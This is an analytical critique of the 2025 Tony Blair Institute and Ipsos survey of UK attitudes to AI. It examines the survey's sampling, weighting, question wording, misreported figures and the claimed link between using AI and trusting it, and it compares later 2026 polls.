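# The Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos poll on UK attitudes to AI

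## Who ran the survey and how people were chosen

The research company Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults across the United Kingdom about artificial intelligence (AI) between 30 May and 4 June 2025, working with the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the former prime minister's policy institute. Ipsos asked what people knew about AI, whether they used it, and whether they saw it as more of a risk or more of an opportunity. TBI published the results on 22 September 2025 in a paper, urging the government to build public trust so that people take up AI faster. TBI's press release, *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), led with the finding that 39% of adults saw AI as more of a risk for the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity.

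The poll followed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Keir Starmer announced as prime minister in January 2025 to speed up the development and use of AI in the UK, including in public services. In *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) supports that aim but worries that the public does not share the government's enthusiasm. It argues that ministers will struggle to carry out the plan without broad support. TBI wanted to know how many people use AI, what stops the rest, and how opinion varies between groups, so that policy could improve attitudes. It therefore had a position to argue for, as think tanks ordinarily do, but that doesn't show whether the sample was good or bad.

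Ipsos carries out surveys and evaluations for paying clients, and its UK public affairs team has more than 300 specialists. Two Ipsos researchers, Daniel Cameron and Ben Roff, co-wrote the TBI paper, so Ipsos helped interpret the results as well as doing the fieldwork.

### Three waves and their sponsors

The 2025 survey was the third round, or wave, of a series that Ipsos had started on its own.

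| Wave | Fieldwork | Adults aged 16 and over | Outside partner or client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14–20 September 2023 | 5,098 | none named |
| 2 | 21–27 March 2024 | 5,150 | none named |
| 3 | 30 May–4 June 2025 | 3,727 | TBI |

Ipsos presents the first two waves as its own research in *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) and *Public Trust in AI* (2024). Descriptions of the third wave vary. TBI calls it a poll that TBI and Ipsos conducted together. In *What the UK thinks about AI*, Ipsos describes research "in partnership with" TBI, both in the technical note and in the text above it. The Oxford Internet Institute, whose professor Helen Margetts is another co-author, says Ipsos did the polling "on behalf of TBI", wording that makes TBI the client. Neither TBI nor Ipsos states in its account of the survey who paid or how they split the cost.

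Some figures in TBI's paper come from government surveys, work by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and the two earlier Ipsos waves. For confidence in AI skills by industry, the paper combines 1,868 workers from 2025 with 2,506 from March 2024, because one wave has too few people in most industries.

When the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) advises ministers to talk about popular uses of AI, it wrongly credits two figures to the TBI/Ipsos survey: 66% of people are comfortable with AI analysing traffic data, and only 10% with AI targeting political messages. Both come from the September 2023 wave and were reported by Ipsos that autumn, well before TBI was involved, so they are nearly two years too old to quote as 2025 opinion. Earlier in the same paper, TBI credits them to a separate Ipsos survey, so the error looks like careless editing.

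### From a letter to a weighted answer

All three samples came from the KnowledgePanel, a standing group of more than 25,000 people that Ipsos set up in August 2020. Ipsos recruits members by picking addresses at random and posting letters inviting the people who live there to join, whereas most online panels consist of people who signed up on their own initiative. This makes it a random-probability panel, meaning that every household had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Ipsos described the chance as "equal" in its 2024 report, but the method doesn't require equal chances because weighting can correct for differences. For each survey, Ipsos draws a sample of members, who answer online. The UK Government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings* also used the panel, drawing on answers from 1,189 members in early 2024.

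Ipsos gives households without internet access a tablet, a free but restricted data connection and technical help. This is especially important in a poll about AI, because people without a connection can hardly use ChatGPT, and a sample without them would overstate both use of AI and familiarity with it. TBI cites an estimate by the regulator Ofcom that more than 1.7 million UK households lack internet access.

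Including older people matters for the same reason. In the 2025 wave, 77% of retired respondents had not used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request) in their personal lives, against 47% of all adults. Some polls leave out the oldest people. Ipsos' *Britons are open to the use of AI in the NHS*, from spring 2025, used two online surveys of about 1,100 people each, with an upper age limit of 75. People aged 75 and over make up 11% of the weighted KnowledgePanel sample.

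The tablets only partly solve the problem of reaching people who are offline, because someone who accepts a device from a research company and fills in questionnaires on it is already a little less offline than someone who threw the letter away. Neither TBI's appendix nor Ipsos's technical note includes the number of the 3,727 respondents who answered on such a tablet.

Finally, Ipsos weights the sample, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one, so that it matches the population on age, gender, region, education, ethnicity, number of adults in the household and local deprivation (in five bands). The data tables, published as Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025), show how much the weighting changed the sample's age mix. The average weights and margins below are calculated from the bases in those tables.

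| Age | People interviewed | Count after weighting | Average weight | Margin on a 50% answer, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 127 | 447 | 3.5 | ±8.7 points |
| 25–34 | 276 | 608 | 2.2 | ±5.9 |
| 35–44 | 434 | 609 | 1.4 | ±4.7 |
| 45–54 | 619 | 599 | 1.0 | ±3.9 |
| 55–64 | 901 | 596 | 0.7 | ±3.3 |
| 65–74 | 887 | 451 | 0.5 | ±3.3 |
| 75+ | 483 | 417 | 0.9 | ±4.5 |

About 61% of respondents were 55 or older, and weighting reduces that group's share to 39%. Ipsos deliberately interviewed extra people in some places so that TBI could report on regions, and the 203 respondents in Northern Ireland count as 135 after weighting. (Ipsos's notes refer to "British" adults, but the sample covers the whole UK.) This oversampling doesn't explain the shortage of young people. Either few of them join the panel or few of them answer, and outsiders can't tell which because there is no published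 response rate for this wave.

Weighting made little difference to the headline results. Ipsos reports both unweighted and weighted totals, and on the economy question the share choosing risk was 40% before weighting and 39% after.

Weighting can correct only for the traits it includes. People who answer a letter from a pollster, join a panel and keep responding may be more dutiful, more curious or more trusting of institutions than others of the same age and education, which could affect their views of AI. The tables break answers down by vote at the July 2024 general election, which was not a weighting variable, so they allow a rough test. About 73% of the weighted sample had voted for a party, while official turnout was about 60% of registered voters and lower as a share of all adults. Among those with a recorded vote, 38% had chosen Labour, compared with 34% of the national vote.

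Some of the gap arises because people misremember and exaggerate their voting, but it still suggests that the sample is somewhat more engaged in politics than the public. Views on AI and the economy differ only moderately between the parties' voters, and adjusting the party shares to match the real result would change the 39% by less than a percentage point. It would be harder to detect whether the sample was unusually interested in technology or unusually averse to it, because there is no official count for comparison.

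### Margins of error, and the 127 youngest respondents

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving a particular answer and n is the number asked. With p at 0.39 and n at 3,727, the margin is 1.6 points either way. If Ipsos repeated the survey many times and chance were the only source of error, about 19 in 20 of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure.

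Weighting widens the margin of error because a sample in which a few people count three or four times gives less precise estimates than an unweighted sample of the same size. A common approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With the age weights alone, the 3,727 respondents are equivalent to about 2,600, and the margin grows to about 1.9 points. The other weighting variables will have widened it a little further, but it is still far smaller than the gap between 39% and 20%.

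Chance also causes less of the error in polls than other factors do. The British Polling Council, which promotes openness in the industry, requires its members to state with voting-intention polls that, based on recent general elections, there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the estimate. That figure doesn't apply directly to a survey about AI, because election polls have their own difficulties, especially turnout, but it is a better guide than the textbook formula to how far off a careful poll can be.

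Sampling error is larger for small groups. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) describes age as the strongest predictor of attitudes to AI, citing the finding that only 16% of people aged 16 to 24 see AI as primarily a risk, rising to 41% at ages 65 to 74. The younger group had 127 people, so the 16% has a margin of error of about 6 points before weighting, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. TBI also says in a chart heading that more than 30% of the same age group see AI mainly as an opportunity. That figure has a margin of about 8 points, though TBI gives no base size for the chart.

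The contrast between young and old still holds, because the 25-point gap is more than three times its margin of error. But a sample of 127 young people is too small to measure their views precisely or to divide them further into students and workers or men and women. The press release's broader claim, that adults under 35 view AI more positively, is better supported because it rests on 403 interviews. TBI also suggests that the public may grow more accepting as today's young people age. A single survey of any size cannot establish this, because it cannot separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation.

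Another problem with the 16% figure is that TBI does not name the question behind it. In Ipsos's tables, 43% of the same 127 people called AI more of a risk to the economy, and 65% called it more of a risk to national security. The 16% must come from a different question, most probably the one about risk to oneself.

### What the pollster had to disclose

Readers can make checks like these only if the pollster publishes the necessary information. Ipsos, like most large UK pollsters, belongs to the British Polling Council. The council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires each published poll to include the client's name, the dates, the interviewing method, the population represented, the sample size and the area covered. Within two working days, or on request, the pollster must also provide a description of the sampling and weighting, and tables with the exact questions in the order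 they were asked and the bases before and after weighting.

A client who pays for a poll may keep the results private. If the client publishes some of them, the British Polling Council's rules apply to those results, and the pollster must also release any unpublished findings that cast doubt on them. The Council does not vouch for a poll's quality. According to its *Making A Complaint*, it has no remit over methodology and does not take up complaints about sampling or question wording.

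The rule about naming the client exists so that readers can take into account the interests behind a poll. Alastair McCapra, head of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, defended it in PoliticsHome's *The cost of concealment* (2026), after two newspapers printed JL Partners polls without mentioning that the polls were commissioned for Reform UK. He thinks a client may fairly lead with its strongest finding, as long as it does not hide its name.

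TBI did well on disclosure. Its name is on the paper, and the appendix gives the dates, the panel, the sample size and the weighting variables. The appendix does not reproduce the questionnaire or link to the tables, which are on Ipsos's website. The main file there contains Tables 1 to 91 and is dated 22 September 2025, the day the paper came out.

A second file, also titled Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025), is in a November 2025 folder on the same site and starts at Table 76. It appears to be the end of a longer document whose first 75 tables are missing. The September file includes Tables 1 to 75, but the second file does not continue from it, because both files have tables numbered 76 to 91. The second file has an earlier date, 16 June 2025, and its footer refers to a draft of the data marked for internal use. Its job number, fieldwork dates and weighted bases all match those in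 the September file, so both files cover the same respondents with the same weights.

The second file contains questions that asked people to choose between two options, each with a stated drawback, such as quicker sorting of NHS patients by AI or slower sorting by staff. TBI's paper gives no figures from these questions. Ipsos released some of the answers separately in *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, presenting them as findings from its own AI tracker without mentioning TBI. The published documents do not show whether Ipsos paid for those questions itself, in which case it had no client to name, or TBI paid for them and should have been named in the release.

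Because the numbers overlap, readers can't tell from the two files whether respondents were given the NHS choice before or after the general questions on risk and opportunity. The order matters because an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one.

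## What people said and how the questions were worded

Ipsos asked people whether they saw AI as more of a risk or more of an opportunity, with separate questions about the economy, society, public services, national security and them personally. TBI took its headline from the answers on the economy. The shares below come from the weighted counts at the top of the columns in Ipsos's tables.

| Subject | More of a risk | More of an opportunity | Neither of these answers |
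|---|---|---|---|
| UK society | 45% | 16% | 38% |
| UK economy | 39% | 20% | 40% |
| Public services | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| You personally | 31% | 23% | 46% |

The Tony Blair Institute reports that 59% chose risk for national security, a higher share than for the economy, society or their own lives. The headline's "almost twice as many" is right for the economy, but the ratio is nearly three to one for society and about four to three for people's own lives. Leading with the economy makes sense in a paper about a growth plan, but readers who remember only the headline may take it for the public's view of AI in general.

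The headline also leaves out the largest group on the economy question, the 40% who chose neither risk nor opportunity, slightly more than chose risk. TBI doesn't list the answer options in its text or press release, but in the March 2024 wave Ipsos let people answer that AI was as much of an opportunity as a risk. Pollsters seldom change the options in a tracking question, because doing so spoils the comparison between waves, so probably most of the 40% gave that answer and the rest didn't know.

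A small change of wording in the Tony Blair Institute's press release makes the omission worse. The release says that 39% of Britons "see AI as a risk to the economy", but these people had said that AI was *more* of a risk than an opportunity. People who thought it was equally both also see a risk and an opportunity, yet the release doesn't count them under either heading.

TBI's paper is inconsistent on the same point. TBI writes that people generally see AI "as much of a risk as an opportunity", but the heading directly below gives the 39% and 20% figures. The first statement makes sense only if the middle group is counted. TBI also calls opinion on personal risk "finely balanced" in its summary, citing people aged 45 to 54, who split 29% to 27%. Among all adults the split was 31% to 23%, a gap too wide to attribute to chance.

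### How distrust of AI content became "the main barrier"

Ipsos asked people what they saw as barriers to using generative AI. The most common answer was a lack of trust in AI content, at 38%, followed by data privacy at 32%, ethics at 28%, cost at 15% and lack of access to the tools at 3%. These shares add up to 116%, so people could name more than one barrier.

The Tony Blair Institute describes the result correctly in the body of its paper, as the share of respondents who cite distrust of AI content as *a* barrier. On the first page of the summary, it calls this "lack of trust in AI". In the recommendations, it says 38% name distrust of content as "the main barrier to adoption", and it repeats "main barrier" twice in the press release.

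Both changes in wording affect the meaning. People may distrust AI content simply because they know chatbots make things up, which TBI itself calls a rational worry, and still be happy for AI to adjust traffic lights. The 38% figure also doesn't show that this was the "main" barrier, because it includes everyone who mentioned it, and some of them may have cared more about privacy or cost.

It is also doubtful that distrust of content keeps most non-users away. TBI reports that younger people cite it more often than older people do, and that it is a significant concern even among people who use AI every week, for whom it can hardly be a barrier to starting. Among people aged 55 and over, who are less likely to use AI, the most common answer was a lack of interest, and better chatbots give uninterested people no particular reason to start.

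### How many people use AI

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) published contradictory statements about how many people use generative AI. In its paper, TBI reported that more than half of adults had used it in the past 12 months. In the press release, TBI first wrote that nearly half had not, which matches the paper, but a few paragraphs later wrote that "more than half of respondents had not used AI".

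The Ipsos tables show that the later sentence in the press release is wrong. About 47% of adults had never used generative AI in their personal lives, and about 45% of workers had never used it at work. The 47% includes everyone who had never used it in either setting, so the share of complete non-users cannot be higher than that. It is probably somewhat lower, because some people use AI only at work.

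The same release gives two figures for weekly use, 25% and 26%. TBI's paper reports that 19% of adults use AI weekly in their personal lives and 23% of workers use it weekly at work, so the combined figure could well be 25%. The 26% may be a rounding difference or a mistake, since the release also gives 26% as the share of weekly users at work who see AI as a risk to society.

The Tony Blair Institute's summary contains two errors. It gives 23% as the share of UK adults who use generative AI weekly in their work, but that figure covers only people with jobs. The share of all adults is about 13%. The summary then describes the proportion who know at least a fair amount about AI as a "similar percentage", but the figure in the body of the paper is 34%, with 54% knowing a little and 11% knowing nothing or never having heard of AI.

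### AI at work and in schools

Workers mostly expected AI to help them. Among those confident in their AI skills, 66% thought it would help with parts of their job over the next 12 months, and 1% thought it would eliminate the job. Among those who were not confident, 45% expected help, 31% expected no effect and about one in ten didn't know. A year is a short time for AI to eliminate a job, so these answers are weak evidence of what people fear over five or ten years.

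The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) later presents the 21-point difference between the two groups as a finding of its regression analysis, a method that adjusts for other differences between people. But 21 is exactly the unadjusted difference between 66 and 45. TBI also says the confident workers were more likely to see AI as helping their job "rather than a replacement threat". But few people in either group expected replacement, and the less confident workers differed mainly in being more likely to expect no change.

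People were much more comfortable with some uses of AI at work than with others. Some 40% were comfortable with AI personalising training programmes, but 17% were comfortable with AI monitoring employees.

TBI reports that 37% were comfortable with AI tutors in secondary schools and 30% in primary schools. The Ipsos tables show that 32% were uncomfortable with them in secondary schools and 42% in primary schools, so opinion was slightly favourable for secondary schools but clearly unfavourable for primary. People aged 16 to 24 were the most uncomfortable with AI tutors in primary schools, at 56%, although only 127 people of that age took part.

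Ipsos described AI tutors as programs that adapt to a pupil's pace and give feedback, but then asked how comfortable people were with "using AI to create personalised learning materials and resources", so these figures don't quite measure comfort with tutors. A parent might accept a worksheet that a teacher had made with AI but object to a program that teaches the child. The introduction also listed benefits and no drawbacks, so if it influenced the answers, it probably made them more favourable.

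Ipsos then asked about AI handling some of the tasks that teachers do now, which could free teachers to give pupils more direct support. Even with that possible benefit, slightly fewer people said they were comfortable with this, at 33% for secondary schools and 28% for primary schools.

### The NHS question that TBI left out

In the same wave, Ipsos asked people to choose between two ways for the NHS to triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care. One was to use AI tools to help with triage and save time and money, even if "patients may not initially be assessed by a human". The other was to keep triage human-led so that a person assesses patients early on, even if this "takes longer and costs more".

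Human-led triage won by 52% to 38%. Another 6% chose neither and 4% didn't know.

| Group | AI triage | Human-led triage |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 52% |
| Men | 47% | 44% |
| Women | 29% | 59% |
| Use AI at least weekly in personal life | 57% | 35% |
| Never use AI in personal life | 28% | 60% |
| Household income up to £25,999 | 29% | 59% |
| Household income £100,000 and above | 56% | 36% |

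Men were almost evenly divided between AI and human triage, while women preferred a human by two to one. Support for AI triage was between 35% and 41% in every age group, a surprisingly narrow range given that TBI calls age the strongest predictor of attitudes. Health and social care staff, who would have to work with the system, answered almost exactly as everyone else did.

Ipsos also asked both groups for their main reason. Of those who preferred human-led triage, 32% wanted to speak to a human about their health, 30% trusted human judgment more, and 24% were worried about AI's accuracy and safety. Only 3% named privacy, and 2% said the current system works well. Many in this group would presumably still want a human if the AI became more accurate. Of those who chose AI, 30% hoped for shorter waiting times and 8% named cost savings for the NHS.

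The wording has faults, though they don't all favour the same side. It presents the drawback of AI triage as a possibility (patients "may not" see a human at first) but the drawbacks of human triage as facts, which should have helped AI. But "continue to use" makes human triage the familiar choice, and early assessment by a person is attractive to patients. Neither option indicates which method makes fewer dangerous mistakes, so people had to make their own assumptions.

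The bigger problem is that Ipsos didn't offer triage in which AI makes a first assessment and a nurse checks it before anything happens to the patient. Some of both the 52% and the 38% might have accepted that. The result is good evidence that people value early contact with a human enough to accept delay and expense for it, at least when answering a survey, but weaker evidence that they want no AI in triage.

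TBI's paper includes the school results but not the triage results, which come just before them in the tables. On health, it relies on TBI's own 2022 survey, in which 54% of UK respondents found it acceptable for AI to diagnose minor health problems and 49% said the same of fatal diseases. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because diagnosis and triage are different tasks. But the 2025 triage question was newer and closer to a decision the NHS might face.

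### Other choices with a price attached

Two further questions followed the same pattern as the one on triage. In the first, Ipsos asked how the government should approach AI adoption. Only 23% wanted rapid adoption to make the UK a global leader and help create new jobs, even if jobs elsewhere were lost faster or in greater numbers. Another 60% preferred a more cautious approach to protect existing jobs and give people time to adapt, even if the UK might fall behind.

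More people chose caution than rapid adoption in every age group, and the gap was widest among people aged 16 to 24 (69% to 18%). People who used AI at least weekly in their personal lives also preferred caution, by 49% to 39%. The wording favoured caution, the opposite of the triage question, because the only downside it gave for caution was "potentially falling behind", while rapid adoption came with job losses. A 37-point lead is too large for the word "potentially" to explain.

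This result is directly relevant to a paper whose subtitle is about accelerating adoption. The Tony Blair Institute's summary mentions that women "prefer a more cautious approach to adopting AI", which may be based on this question. In the tables, 63% of women chose caution, but so did 57% of men.

On the second question, 47% wanted the government to prioritise an AI system that the UK owns and runs, even if that took more time and money. Another 32% wanted it to help people and organisations use the best tools from anywhere in the world. Among the youngest adults, 50% chose the best tools from anywhere and 32% chose a British system.

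The clearest effect of wording appeared when Ipsos changed one clause in a question about AI automating some administrative tasks in the public sector. With the clause "to potentially save money", 41% were comfortable and 29% uncomfortable. With "even if it might lead to some job losses" instead, 32% were comfortable and 42% uncomfortable. Net comfort, the comfortable share minus the uncomfortable share, fell from plus 13 points to minus 10.

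The same people answered both versions, so some may have noticed the contrast and adjusted their second answer. Even so, a campaigner for automation and a trade union could each quote an accurate figure from this survey and give opposite impressions.

Ipsos also tested arguments in favour of AI in public services. The more popular one compared AI to email and said it would give frontline staff more time to help people; 40% found it convincing and 28% unconvincing. Fewer people were convinced by an argument about cutting costs, speeding up decisions and not letting Britain fall behind, which 36% found convincing and 32% unconvincing. Because the question included only arguments in favour, the results can help a government choose between the two, but they don't show how convincing people would find either one after hearing an opponent's reply.

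### A gap of 56 points, or 110

TBI reports a gap of 56 percentage points between the most and least popular uses of AI. The gap comes from Ipsos's earlier waves, in which 66% of respondents were comfortable with AI analysing traffic data and 10% with AI targeting political messages.

The Tony Blair Institute also gives the 56-point gap right after a measure it doesn't match. That measure is net comfort, which was plus 53 points for traffic and minus 57 for political targeting, a gap of 110 points. Both calculations are valid, but the 56-point gap compares only the shares of people who were comfortable. The 110-point gap also includes those who were uncomfortable, about 13% for traffic and 67% for political targeting.

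Ipsos's 2025 figures are enough to support TBI's broader point that opinion depends heavily on what the AI is for. Only 15% were comfortable with AI weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, while 66% were uncomfortable. For AI that gives military commanders information, 31% were comfortable and 43% uncomfortable, and for intelligence gathering, 39% were comfortable and 34% uncomfortable. Ipsos introduced all three as uses of AI "in weapons systems", which is an odd description of intelligence gathering and may have put some people off. Net comfort was 65 points lower for autonomous weapons than for office automation that saves money.

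## Whether using AI makes people trust it

People who use AI worry about it much less than people who don't. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) reports that in the 2025 survey, 56% of people who had not used generative AI in the past 12 months saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at least weekly at work. In its summary, TBI calls this "a self-reinforcing spiral", in which trust and use increase each other. If so, persuading people to try AI would by itself improve public opinion, and much of TBI's policy advice depends on that.

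The two figures describe only the 1,868 adults in work, about half the sample, according to TBI's chart note. The summary compares "weekly AI users" with "non-users" as if the figures covered everyone. The comparison leaves out retired people, most of whom had never used AI. Ipsos also asked separately about using AI at work and at home, so the 56% probably describes workers who never use AI in their jobs, some of whom may use it at home.

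The 30-point gap between workers who use AI weekly at work and those who never use it there is too large to be due to chance. Ipsos interviewed 361 people in the first group and 935 in the second, which gives the difference a margin of error of between 5 and 6 points before weighting.

### The regression

Weekly users differ from non-users in other ways, age above all, and those differences could account for some of the gap. The Tony Blair Institute therefore ran a linear regression on all 3,727 respondents. This method finds the equation that best predicts an answer from several characteristics at once, and estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same. The answer TBI wanted to predict was whether someone saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for society. A model of this kind usually looks like this:

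chance of answering "opportunity" = a + b₁ × (uses AI weekly) + b₂ × (cites distrust of AI content) + b₃ × (woman) + b₄ × (graduate) + other terms

Each characteristic in brackets counts as 1 if the person has it and 0 if not, so b₁ is the difference between a weekly user and a less frequent user of the same age, gender, income and so on. TBI's chart note lists age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity as controls, and its text also lists trust in AI.

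TBI found that weekly AI users were "20 per cent" more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society. People who cited distrust of AI content as a barrier were 13 per cent less likely, women were 6 per cent less likely than men, and graduates were 5 per cent more likely. "Per cent" here could mean a relative change or a change in percentage points. About 16% of all adults saw AI as more of an opportunity for society. A 20% relative increase on that figure would give about 19%, while an increase of 20 percentage points would give 36%.

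| Characteristic | TBI's figure | Read as a relative change from 16% | Read as percentage points from 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI weekly | +20 | 19% | 36% |
| Cites distrust of AI content | −13 | 14% | 3% |
| Woman | −6 | 15% | 10% |
| Graduate | +5 | 17% | 21% |

TBI almost certainly meant percentage points. A linear regression on a yes-or-no answer gives results in percentage points, and converting them to relative changes takes an extra step that TBI doesn't mention. If the figures were relative changes, the difference between men and women would also be about one point, which a survey of this size can't reliably detect. TBI does write "percentage points" for its 21-point skills figure, but that is probably the unadjusted gap rather than a regression result.

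The effect of weekly use is large if it is read as percentage points. Weekly users are about a quarter of adults and are already included in the 16% average, so the model implies roughly 31% for weekly users and 11% for everyone else.

But the regression predicts optimism about AI's effect on society, not trust. TBI used distrust of AI content as one of the variables to explain that optimism, so the 20-point difference is between people who gave the same answer about distrust. If using AI makes people trust its output, and that trust makes them more optimistic, then holding distrust constant hides that part of the effect and the 20-point figure is too low. If distrust instead keeps people from using AI, TBI was right to hold it constant. The regression can't show whether AI use or distrust came first.

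### Which comes first

The gap between users and non-users could arise in at least three ways. People might try ChatGPT, find it useful and think better of AI as a result. They might instead have started using AI because they already liked the idea of it. Or a third factor, such as an interest in gadgets or a job that AI suits, might make people both more willing to use AI and more hopeful about it. All three would produce the same gap in a survey that each person answers only once.

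TBI's controls cover some factors that could affect both AI use and trust in AI, but leave out others. Politics could be one such factor, since Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, examine how political orientation shapes attitudes to AI. Ipsos recorded how people voted in 2024 and whether they trusted the government, the civil service and the media, but TBI lists none of these among its controls.

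Attitudes probably also affect use. The Tony Blair Institute assumes this when it describes distrust as a barrier to adoption. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, 42% deliberately limited how much they used AI, most often because of concerns about privacy and security.

TBI points to other surveys with the same pattern. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found more concern about AI among people with little digital experience. TBI also cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which 68% of children who used generative AI found it exciting, compared with 22% of those who didn't. TBI concludes that the relationship is robust, and it probably is. These surveys make the link more certain, but they too don't show whether using AI makes people view it more positively or people who already view it positively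 are more likely to use it.

TBI calls the relationship between using AI and trusting it "potentially circular" in its chapter on the data, and warns in its appendix that the results are no evidence of what any policy would cause. But it doesn't keep to that warning in the rest of the paper. Immediately after admitting the circularity, it writes that "regardless of causality" the link has implications for how adoption "might create its own momentum". Adoption can only create its own momentum if using AI changes people's minds, so that each new group of users makes the next one easier to win over. If enthusiasts simply sign up first, adoption should get harder as it reaches people who were never keen.

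TBI does the same in its recommendations. It argues for public events by saying the 30-point gap helps "underscore the importance of direct experience", and writes that the regression "demonstrates the importance of addressing skills gaps". Events and training may still be worth funding, but by TBI's own standard these numbers can't show that either would change opinion.

### What happened as use spread

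Between Ipsos's March 2024 wave and its 2025 one, AI use spread quickly and worry about AI rose. If using AI makes people less worried, worry should have fallen, unless something else pushed it up.

| Measure | March 2024 | May–June 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who never use generative AI at work | 65% | 45% | −20 |
| Adults who never use it in their personal lives | 63% | 47% | −16 |
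| Adults who know at least a fair amount about AI | 26% | 34% | +8 |
| More of a risk to society | 39% | 45% | +6 |
| More of a risk to the economy | 33% | 39% | +6 |
| More of a risk to public services | 32% | 38% | +6 |
| More of a risk to national security | 53% | 59% | +6 |
| More of a risk to you personally | 29% | 31% | +2 |

The six-point rises are well outside the margin of error, but the change in personal risk may be due to chance. The share who saw AI mainly as an opportunity fell by three points for society, the economy and public services. People used AI more and knew more about it, or thought they did, but their view of its effect on the country got worse.

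TBI's 30-point gap between non-users and weekly users gives a rough prediction of how growing use should have changed views of risk. If 20% of workers had started using AI and all moved from the non-users' views to those of weekly users, the share of workers who saw a risk to society would have fallen by 6 points (0.20 × 30). Ipsos's trend figures on risk cover all adults, though, and non-use in personal life fell by 16 points, which gives a drop of about 5. Many new users only use AI now and then, so a gap of 20 points is probably more realistic, which gives a drop of about 3. If nothing else had changed, between 34% and 36% of adults should therefore have seen AI as more of a risk to society in 2025, but the actual figure was about ten points higher.

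Changes in the questions could distort the comparison. In 2024 Ipsos asked how often people had used generative AI and offered "very often", "fairly often", "not very often" and "not at all". TBI reports the 2025 answers by how often people used it in the past 12 months, from every day to never. A person who had tried ChatGPT once might have picked "not at all" from the first list but counted as a user on the second, which would exaggerate the growth in use. The 12-month limit has the opposite effect, because it excludes people who tried AI earlier and gave up. Neither effect is likely to be close to 20 points.

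The risk-or-opportunity question looks more stable. Ipsos's 2025 tables group people by the same subjects and the same two answers, although different questions earlier in the survey could still have influenced how people responded. The 2024 report gives the base of its risk chart as 5,098, the size of the September 2023 sample, but 5,150 people took part in March 2024. Either the note or the chart may be out of date. The comparison holds either way, because Ipsos found no significant shifts between those two waves.

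### Use and worry in 2026

More people have started using AI since then. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, found in its 2025–26 survey that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. In YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in 2026, half of Britons used AI every week, compared with about a quarter in the Ipsos survey a year earlier. Pollsters define AI and its use differently, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

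Worry has also continued to grow, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in 2026. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that the share of adults in Great Britain who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. ONS added self-driving vehicles to its examples of AI between those dates, but that is a small change beside a 13-point rise. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them nearly doubled, from 14% in November 2023 to 27%. The share who agreed fell only from 38% to 36%, so most of the new pessimists seem to have been undecided before.

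Ipsos's other surveys show the same trend. In Ipsos's *The British reserve* (2026), 62% of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous. Only 29% found them exciting, 8 points fewer than in 2025. Half of Britons said they used AI tools that they didn't fully trust, so use can evidently spread without much trust. Ipsos's *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (September 2026) found that 35% thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, down 7 points in a year, while 49% disagreed, up 8 points.

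King's College London found a smaller change. The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, slightly more than sampling error could produce.

These surveys are also mixed on whether heavy users worry less. Young people use AI far more than older people. In the June 2026 ONS survey, 20% of people aged 16 to 29 had not knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with 66% of those aged 70 and over. The share who saw more risks than benefits did not differ between age groups, but 47% of the youngest group expected to benefit personally, compared with 16% of the oldest.

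Using AI could still affect how much people worry about its risks. Among those aged 16 to 29, 47% thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over. Young people's fear for their jobs could be cancelling out any reassurance they get from using AI.

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), based on surveys by Opinium in April, found that 77% of university students used AI at least a few times a month for their studies, while 46% of workers used it that often for their jobs. Students were also more likely than the public to agree that AI was good for humanity (43% against 24%), which fits TBI's view. But more students than members of the public expected AI to eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause civil unrest (34% against 22%). Students with experience of AI evidently still disagree about it. Very few of either sex avoided it altogether,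 but 52% of the men and under 40% of the women thought it was positive for humanity.

The consultancy EY's 2026 AI Sentiment Index contradicts TBI more directly. According to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*, it found that the most frequent users were the most concerned, particularly educated white-collar workers. In TBI's regression, graduates and white-collar workers were more optimistic. Both findings could be right, since a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still worry about who is accountable when it goes wrong. Similarly, Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reports that 21% of adults who were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI used it every day.

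### Warier users, even warier non-users

TBI could fairly reply that users can remain more positive than non-users while both groups become warier, perhaps because of news about jobs, fraud or accidents. In that case, using AI might still reassure people, and worry would have risen faster without it.

The Ipsos figures are compatible with this. If non-users were 20 points more likely than users to see a risk to society in both waves, the totals of 39% and 45% would mean that the share seeing a risk rose from about 46% to 56% among non-users and from about 26% to 36% among users. The share would have risen by nine or ten points in each group, and the spread of AI use would have offset about three of those points in the total.

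But the offset is real only if using AI changed the new users' minds. If they were already less worried than other non-users, the total would have risen just as much had they never used ChatGPT. Even on the Tony Blair Institute's reading, wider use had too little effect to stop opinion getting worse. The institute comes close to admitting this when it discusses other research in which concern had grown since 2022, and remarks that "familiarity is not automatically breeding acceptance".

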